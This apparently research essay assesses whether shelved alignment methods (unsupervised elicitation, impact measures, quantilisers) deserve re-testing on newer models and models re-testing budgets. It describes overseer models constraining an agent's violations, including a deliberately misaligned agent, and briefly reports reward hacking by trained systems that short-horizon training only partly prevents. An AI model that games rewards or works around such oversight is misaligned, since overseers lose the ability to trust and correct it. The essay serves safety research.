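On the misconceptions task, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels when the model had 8 billion parameters, but roughly matched it when the model had 70 billion. The researchers were suspicious of results this good, so they removed the labels from the data files and ran ICM again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

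Researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. In another test, ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for human annotators.

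ICM can't find a concept that isn't already salient to the model. When tested on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The 2023 criticism predicted roughly this result.

#### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that standard datasets had made such methods look too good. They built harder ones in three ways:

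- They added prominent but irrelevant features, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one of the answers.
- They used unbalanced training data, such as computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe.
- They mixed in political claims that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would show less confidence on them.

No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several methods helped only partly. The tests included CCS but not ICM. In place of ICM, the researchers used a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples repeatedly, guided by its earlier answers. An earlier comparison had found the two about equally accurate, but ICM might still perform better under these conditions.

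CCS is also sensitive to the preceding conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS probes reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions asked on their own, but after longer conversations these probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. An auditor who tested a probe only on isolated questions would miss this failure.

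*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It describes ICM, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways of making a model's answers more coherent with one another. But the stress tests showed that a model's answers can agree with one another and still be about the wrong thing. Neither this theory nor ICM's success on ordinary tasks, which came from a changed method with help from larger models, has yet overcome the 2023 objection.

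### Impact measures

One well-known impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on how an action affects an AI system's ability to pursue other goals. Its penalty is

Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the system could still achieve on goal i after action a in state s, and a₀ is the option of doing nothing. The system maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty, usually after dividing the penalty by a scale.

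Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a short route that breaks a shelf and 8 for a longer one that breaks nothing. If it does nothing, it can still attain three other goals worth 5 points each. Breaking the shelf reduces two of them to 2 and 1, a loss of 7 points. Dividing this by the original total of 15 gives a penalty of about 0.47, which is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the route's points. With λ = 2, the short route still wins, at 9.1 against 8. With λ = 10, the short route scores 5.3, so the robot takes the longer one.

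*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they need to observe the state of the world. Qᵢ is also hard to calculate for any realistic task, and nobody had a principled way to set λ.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a descendant of AUP on current language-model agents, but not the original penalty. They compared their method directly with AUP only in a gridworld. Their version replaces each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller language model, and adjusts λ after every action:

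new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean actions therefore cancel one violation, which pulls the long-run violation rate towards 10%.

The main agent in one experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played a text adventure with moral choices from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with its own concern, such as honesty or harm. Over ten runs of 100 steps, the averages were:

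| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward, but stricter targets did reduce reward. In a separate software-engineering test, the method also kept a deliberately misaligned agent's violations close to the chosen rate, though the agent solved fewer problems.

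These results don't show that the old penalty works on modern agents. The new penalty measures how much overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, rather than how much the action changes the world. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so it penalises even an action that every overseer considers better than the fallback. In the game, a separate set of calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations of every available action, and the method used those counts to choose its fallback. A good baseline for a later test would be a simpler rule that uses the same counts to discard any action with avoidable violations, then picks the most useful of the rest.

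Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls an average rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which are a large part of why researchers want an impact measure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a 2026 guard that is closer to the older idea of avoiding irreversible actions. It blocks an agent's tool calls when their effects would be hard to undo.

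### Why these cases give no revival rate

| Shelved method | What changed in the later work | Result | Original test repeated on newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | New algorithm, much larger game | Less work for players; effect on deception untested | No |
| Short-horizon training | Added approval, new tasks | Prevented multi-step hacking; single-step hacking remains | No |
| Quantilisers | KL penalty and soft best-of-N, developed separately | Some protection, with a weaker guarantee from the KL penalty | No |
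| Contrast-consistent search | Newer models and new questions | Still well behind | Partly |
| The same aim, with ICM | New method, larger models | Matched supplied labels on standard tasks; a cheaper stand-in failed stress tests | No |
| Impact measures | Overseers' scores, self-adjusting penalty | Violations close to the target in a text game | No |

The number of successes in this table depends on the definition of a revival, so the count alone is not enough to conclude that most shelved ideas deserve another chance. None of the five ideas has been revived if the original method must have passed its original test because the model was better, but all five have if any useful result from a related method counts.

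The table also leaves out ideas that nobody went back to and failures that nobody published. Suppose 10 of 100 shelved ideas would work now. Researchers re-test the 20 that look most promising, and 6 succeed. They publish all 6 successes but only 4 of the 14 failures, so a reader sees 6 successes in 10 tests, or 60%, when the true rate is 10%. Publishing every failure would lower the apparent rate only to 30%, because the researchers didn't choose the ideas at random. Without assumptions about the 80 untested ideas, all 20 results together are compatible with any rate from 6% to 86%.

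Changes of name make revivals harder to count. A search for papers on quantilisers would miss the robot experiment, which tests a close relative, but counting that experiment as a revival would credit quantilisers with another method's result. To estimate reliably how often shelved ideas succeed when re-tested, researchers would have to list the ideas before re-testing any of them, choose a random sample, fix the criteria for success in advance, and publish every result.

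## How much of a research budget to spend on old ideas

Because nobody has a reliable revival rate, a team can't work out the right share of its budget from past results. It can calculate what a sensible set of re-tests would cost, then ask whether they are worth the money. For each idea, it divides the cost of one run, c, by the number of years between runs, T, and adds up the results:

yearly cost = c₁/T₁ + c₂/T₂ + …

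A hypothetical team with $3 million a year and 15 shelved ideas could regularly re-test all of them for $165,000 a year, or 5.5% of its budget. Ten of the ideas have test packages, so each run costs $2,000, and testing each idea twice a year costs $40,000. The other five are training methods without packages, so each run costs $50,000, and testing each one every two years costs an average of $125,000 a year.

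That excludes maintenance. Arcadia Impact's figures for its collection of tests imply roughly £1,000 per test per quarter, or about $78,000 a year for 15 tests at $1.30 to the pound. Including maintenance would bring the share to about 8%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, again without maintenance:

| Change | Yearly cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $165,000 | 5.5% |
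| Twenty cheap tests instead of ten | $205,000 | 6.8% |
| Ten expensive tests instead of five | $290,000 | 9.7% |
| Expensive tests run in stages, at $6,100 a round every seven months | $92,000 | 3.1% |
| No expensive tests | $40,000 | 1.3% |

The share of a budget that goes to re-testing old ideas depends more on the size of the team's budget than on which tests are on the list. Among the tests themselves, the number of expensive ones affects the share most. Testing the same 15 ideas would take 33% of a $500,000 budget but only 0.55% of a $30 million one, so a percentage that suits one organisation may be useless to another.

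If the team re-tests each idea at the best interval from the earlier formula, its spending rises only with the square root of λ, the yearly chance that a verdict has changed. It spends √(cλL/2) a year on each idea, where L is the yearly loss from overlooking a method that works. With λ at 10% and L at $200,000, as before, the 15 ideas would take 5.2% of the budget. If λ were only 1%, they would take 1.7%, about a third as much.

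### Weitzman's rule for uncertain searches

The calculation above doesn't compare re-tests with new projects. One way to compare them is to use a model from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In the model, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an unknown prize. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize.

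Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the size of the prize already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and stopping. She opens boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stops when her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

If a box contains a prize V with probability p and is otherwise empty, opening it when z is already in hand gains V − z with probability p. Setting that expected gain equal to the cost, c = p(V − z), gives

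z = V − c/p.

Suppose a working method would be worth $1 million. A $2,000 re-run with a 5% chance of success has an index of $1,000,000 − $2,000/0.05 = $960,000. A $200,000 new project with a 20% chance has an index of $1,000,000 − $200,000/0.20 = 0, so it would only break even on average, even if no other method had worked yet. The re-run should come first, even though it will probably fail.

Weitzman's own example shows that the project worth more on its own is not always the one to try first. A company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. After interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because it can fall back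 on alpha if omega fails. But starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 versus 55.9).

Starting with the re-run also has only a modest advantage. If the new project had a 40% chance of success, its index would be $500,000. Starting with the re-run would then be worth $238,000 on average, compared with $228,800 for starting with the project. The $9,200 difference arises mainly because the re-run has a 5% chance of making the $200,000 project unnecessary.

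#### Cheap tests and full revival projects

An index of $960,000 makes the re-run look better than it is, because a good result in a re-run is not yet a method that a developer can use. Suppose that turning it into one costs another $200,000 and works half of the time. The table compares four ways to pursue an idea with a 5% chance of having changed. The last two assume 80% power and a 5% error rate, as in the earlier example of false revivals.

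| Plan | Expected cost | Chance of the prize | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the revival project at once | $200,000 | 2.5% | −$7,000,000 |
| Re-run first, with a perfect test | $12,000 | 2.5% | $520,000 |
| Re-run first, with a realistic test | $19,500 | 2.0% | $25,000 |
| Realistic test, then a $2,000 confirmation run | $9,050 | 1.6% | $434,000 |

Reviving the idea without testing it first is a poor investment. Testing makes it worthwhile, but false positives remove nearly all of the benefit because each one leads to a $200,000 project. Running the test a second time, for another $2,000, restores most of that benefit.

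With the confirmation run included, the idea is worth testing if there is only about a 1.4% chance that its result has changed. If each run cost $50,000, that chance would have to be 34%. On these figures, a team should cut its expensive tests or run them in stages before it changes the cheap ones.

#### Where the assumptions fail

Weitzman states that his model assumes prizes are independent, the searcher opens boxes one at a time and can't abandon one halfway, and no new boxes arrive. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) surveys later work that extends the model.

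*The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on rules of this kind, explains that the searcher pays for every box she opens but keeps only one prize. That assumption fits alignment research badly, because a developer can use a probe and an independent critic together and benefit from both. If prizes add up, the team should compare the expected gain per dollar. The simple re-run still ranks far ahead, at $25 (5% of $1 million for $2,000) compared with $1 for the new project.

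The prize for an old method might also be smaller than the prize for a new one designed for current systems, but the simple re-run would still have a positive index as long as its prize was worth more than $40,000.

The rule's assumption that the boxes are independent is a more serious problem. If debate fails again because judges can't follow technical arguments, other methods that depend on such judges probably will too. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that reveal something about the others, but found no simple rule for doing so. His rule also doesn't apply when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. In his example, a company that could afford only one project should choose alpha, which has the higher expected value. A team with money for just one large project should also compare expected values rather than use the index.

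### Restless bandits

In Weitzman's search model, a box's contents stay the same until someone opens it, but a shelved alignment method may start to work as models improve, even if nobody is testing it. This possibility also makes the usual rules for when to explore and when to exploit less reliable.

Those rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines and has to balance trying unfamiliar ones against playing the best one so far. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, explains that the standard solution assumes a project's state doesn't change while nobody works on it. Under that assumption, an idea that ranks below the others after a failed test will stay there until the others get worse, however much time passes.

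In the late 1980s, the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that a project doesn't change while no one works on it, and called the resulting projects restless bandits. He imagined paying the team for each period in which it leaves a project idle. A project's index is the payment that would make the team indifferent between working on it and leaving it idle. The team then works on the projects with the highest indices.

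For a small example, suppose a team decides once a year whether to re-test an idea, and that it last did so k years ago. If it waits another year, it risks losing about λL for each year since the last test, because the method may have started to work in any of them. With a payment of w for each idle year, testing every k years has an average yearly cost of

[c + λL × k(k − 1)/2 − w(k − 1)] / k.

The index is the value of w at which testing every k years costs the same as testing every k + 1 years:

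w = λL × k(k + 1)/2 − c.

The table applies this to two invented ideas that each cost $50,000 to test. λL is $20,000 a year for idea A and $40,000 a year for idea B, which is more promising.

| Years since last test | Index of idea A | Index of idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $70,000 | $190,000 |

A negative index means the team should wait. Idea A's index turns positive in the second year, which roughly matches its best interval of 2.2 years. If the team tested B last year but hasn't tested A for three years, it should test A next, even though B is more promising in general.

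Whittle's rule is only a heuristic. Niño-Mora notes that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient exact solution exists. The main theoretical support for the rule concerns large numbers of projects. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) studied a relaxed version of the problem, in which a fixed number of projects has to be active only on average. They showed that the relaxation's effect on the reward per project disappears as the number of projects grows without limit, but this result is of little help to a team with 15 projects.

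The model also assumes that projects change independently. In AI, one strong new release can change the odds for many shelved ideas at once. The team should therefore expect re-tests to come due in clusters and may need to save some of its budget for them instead of spending the same amount every month.

### Choosing what to re-test with replication value

Researchers in psychology have a similar problem, because they have far more published findings to check than money to check them. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose ranking the candidates by

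replication value = value × uncertainty.

Value is how important it is to know whether a claim is true. Uncertainty runs from 0, when researchers are sure the claim is true or sure it is false, to 1, when they have no idea. In one of Isager and colleagues' examples, uncertainty is 1 − 2|0.5 − P|, where P is a prediction market's estimate of the chance that the result will replicate. They also suggest considering the gain per dollar when costs differ.

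Here is how that might work for three invented shelved methods, with P as the chance that the method works on current models:

| Method | Value | P | Uncertainty | Replication value | Cost of a run | Replication value per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 5% | 0.1 | 10 | $2,000 | 5.0 |
| E | 60 | 40% | 0.8 | 48 | $50,000 | 1.0 |
| F | 30 | 30% | 0.6 | 18 | $2,000 | 9.0 |

Method E has the highest replication value, but F has the most per dollar. The per-dollar comparison is less secure, because dividing by cost treats replication value as a quantity, and Isager and colleagues defend it only as a ranking. They warn against using it to say that one study is twice as important to replicate as another.

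The formula also treats a 5% chance of success the same as a 95% chance. That makes sense for checking a published claim, where either result is informative. But learning that a shelved method works is usually worth much more than confirming that it doesn't, and Weitzman's index accounts for that difference better. Replication value is more useful when the list also includes methods already in use, because a safeguard that has stopped working can hurt a developer as much as a revived one helps.

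Scores like these need estimates of P, which someone has to supply. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, offer a version that anyone can calculate from public records:

citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√n,

where n is the number of participants. A two-year-old paper with 60 citations and 100 participants scores 2. To test the formula, they compared 167 psychology studies that other researchers had replicated with 4,071 studies from published meta-analyses. The median score was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the others. They describe this as preliminary, since it may show only that the formula agrees with researchers' existing habits.

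Both parts of this version of the formula would mislead someone choosing among shelved alignment methods. Citations measure popularity, so the formula would favour ideas like debate and sparse autoencoders over an obscure idea that nobody tested properly. A large sample lowers the score, but a precise result on a weak model from 2022 may be weak evidence about a model from 2026. A better measure of uncertainty would include how much models have improved at the relevant ability since the last test.

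The recommended procedure is easier to adopt. The team gathers candidates, ranks them with a rough formula, studies the top few closely, and chooses among them. In the close study, the decision record is more useful than any score.

A team that always picks the highest-scoring ideas will never learn how often shelved ideas in general work when re-tested, because of the selection bias described earlier. In the illustrative budget, choosing 5 of the 20 cheap runs at random each year would cost $10,000 a year. A useful estimate would require several years of these runs, or several teams pooling their results.

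Replication value can't determine how large the re-testing budget should be. Isager and colleagues state that it can't be used to compare a replication with a new study.

### Arguments over the size of the share

One argument for spending little on old ideas is that only some of them failed because models were weak. Google DeepMind, for example, didn't blame a weak model for its poor results with sparse autoencoders. But prices and baselines change too, and a cheap test can pay for itself even when the odds of success are very low. This justifies $2,000 tests, but not $50,000 ones or tests of ideas that failed because of a valid argument, whose odds may be well below 1.4%.

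A related argument for favoring new ideas is that they are designed for current systems, while old ones were designed for earlier systems. Anthropic's finding that agents did about as well without human starting ideas also gives some support to favoring new ideas. But a re-run tests this concern if it compares the old method with the best current baseline on a current model, and if the old method wins, its age doesn't matter.

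The argument from scarce attention is harder to answer. At the staffing levels assumed earlier, re-testing the 15 ideas would take about 1,010 hours a year, which is more than half of one full-time job. The five most time-consuming ideas account for 750 of those hours. The checking needs someone experienced enough to notice a bug or a weak baseline, and agents can save setup time but little checking time. A team with one such person might reasonably test only the other ten ideas, which need 260 hours.

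Fashion affects which ideas researchers abandon. An idea that lacks the kind of prominent champion sparse autoencoders had can lose its researchers before anyone tests it well. This is a good reason to keep unfashionable ideas on the list for re-testing, but a weaker reason to spend more on old ideas overall, because fashion also influences which ideas people want to revive.

Faster progress in AI capabilities could justify spending either more or less of the budget on old ideas. It makes verdicts go out of date sooner, which seems to favour spending more. If λ doubles, the best yearly spending on each idea rises by 41%. But faster progress may also shorten how long a revived method is useful. In the earlier example of a method that matters for two years, one well-timed test was worth $20,000. If λ doubles and the method matters for only one year, the test is worth $10,000.

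When a run becomes four times cheaper, the team should run it twice as often, which halves its yearly spending on that idea. The total budget for re-testing should therefore grow only if the lower cost makes enough additional ideas affordable to test. If the cost of a run fell from $2,000 to $500, for example, the illustrative team could re-test twice as many cheap ideas for the same money.

On these figures, a share of about 3%, with expensive tests run in stages, is easier to defend than the original 5.5%. A team would need evidence of frequent revivals to justify 10%.

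### What funders and laboratories pay for

No AI laboratory or alignment funder appears to have published how much of its budget it sets aside for revisiting shelved ideas. The closest precedents are replication programmes in other sciences.

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Bruine, Hillebrink and Man, 2026). It set aside €3 million in 2016. Isager and colleagues report that it could fund only about 10% of the proposals each year, although reviewers rated many of them highly. This demand suggests that researchers will do this kind of work if someone pays for it.

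The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has much larger plans for replication. In a budget summary for a programme called R3PEATS, it proposes $175 million over five years, including $20 million a year for replication centres. NIH's director, Jayanta Bhattacharya, testified to the Senate that the 2027 budget proposed $100 million for a new initiative on reproducibility and replication. These plans may overlap, so the sums shouldn't be added. NIH's whole budget has been above $40 billion a year, so even $100 million would be less than 0.25% of it.

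That percentage is not a good target for alignment research. A biomedical replication checks whether an old finding was right, and human biology doesn't change much in the meantime. An alignment re-run also checks whether the result has changed as models improved, which gives it another way to be useful. On the other hand, the biomedical programmes concentrate on findings that people rely on, and a shelved alignment method is by definition one its developers no longer work on.

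Within alignment, AE Studio comes closest to being a group that looks for good ideas others have missed. The Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes how AE Studio searches for these ideas, works with theorists who need engineers, and builds prototypes, with particular interest in methods that make a model both safer and more capable. The review estimates that the agenda has 15 full-time staff, which would cost about $3 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. But neglected ideas have not necessarily been tested and abandoned. The listed work includes a method for making AI agents more honest and a study of models' reports of subjective experience, and neither appears to repeat a test that someone else had given up on.

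### Who should run the tests

Most re-runs will show no change. If each has a 5% chance of a real revival, someone who does 20 in a year has a 36% chance of finding none, even with perfect tests. Isager and colleagues note that replications already bring researchers less reward than original work does. A null re-run of a forgotten idea will probably bring even less.

NIH acknowledges in its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) that current measures of success rely heavily on publication and citation counts. One of several remedies it has tried is a Replication Prize. WashU (2026), the university of three of the winners, reports that one team received $50,000 for a system that uses AI to test hypotheses on patients' medical records. The system replicated findings from 20 published studies in 3 to 15 minutes each. Another researcher received $5,000 just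 for identifying an area that badly needed replication. A prize like the smaller one could work well for alignment, because people could win it for good suggestions without having to run anything themselves.

The revised plan for R3PEATS also includes "Rigor Scholar Awards", which NIH (2026) hopes will persuade institutions to support researchers who do this work. NIH added nationwide calls for small projects after advisers worried that the programme would replicate only a small group of studies.

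The people who first developed a method can re-run it most cheaply because they know the code, but they have a stake in the result. They may want their idea vindicated, or they may have built a reputation on having been right to drop it. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises NIH on similar grounds for asking its grantees whether it should audit them. For a shelved method, the developers could approve the test plan and answer questions while someone else runs the test and reports the result.

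An outside group could re-run many packages whenever a strong new model appears. It would only have to set up access to the model once, and it could reuse what it had learned about common faults. This would work best for prompting methods, because methods that need the weights of a closed model still depend on the developer. The developer could assign one engineer at a time to those re-tests and rotate the job every few months, so that nobody spends years getting only null results.

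Junior researchers could also run the re-tests, since re-running a known experiment is good training. A student can follow a package and check the result against a reference model. But a student who needs a publication has a strong incentive to try extra prompts until something works.

The payment should therefore not depend on the result. A funder could offer a fixed fee for a completed re-run, with the prompts, baseline and number of questions agreed in advance, and pay it when the raw outputs are public. A $100,000 fund would pay for about 50 tests at $2,010 each, the cost in the earlier example. The funder should choose which methods to re-test, either itself or with independent advice. Isager and colleagues warn that applicants could inflate the score of a study they already wanted to replicate, for instance by linking to it on social media to raise its attention score.
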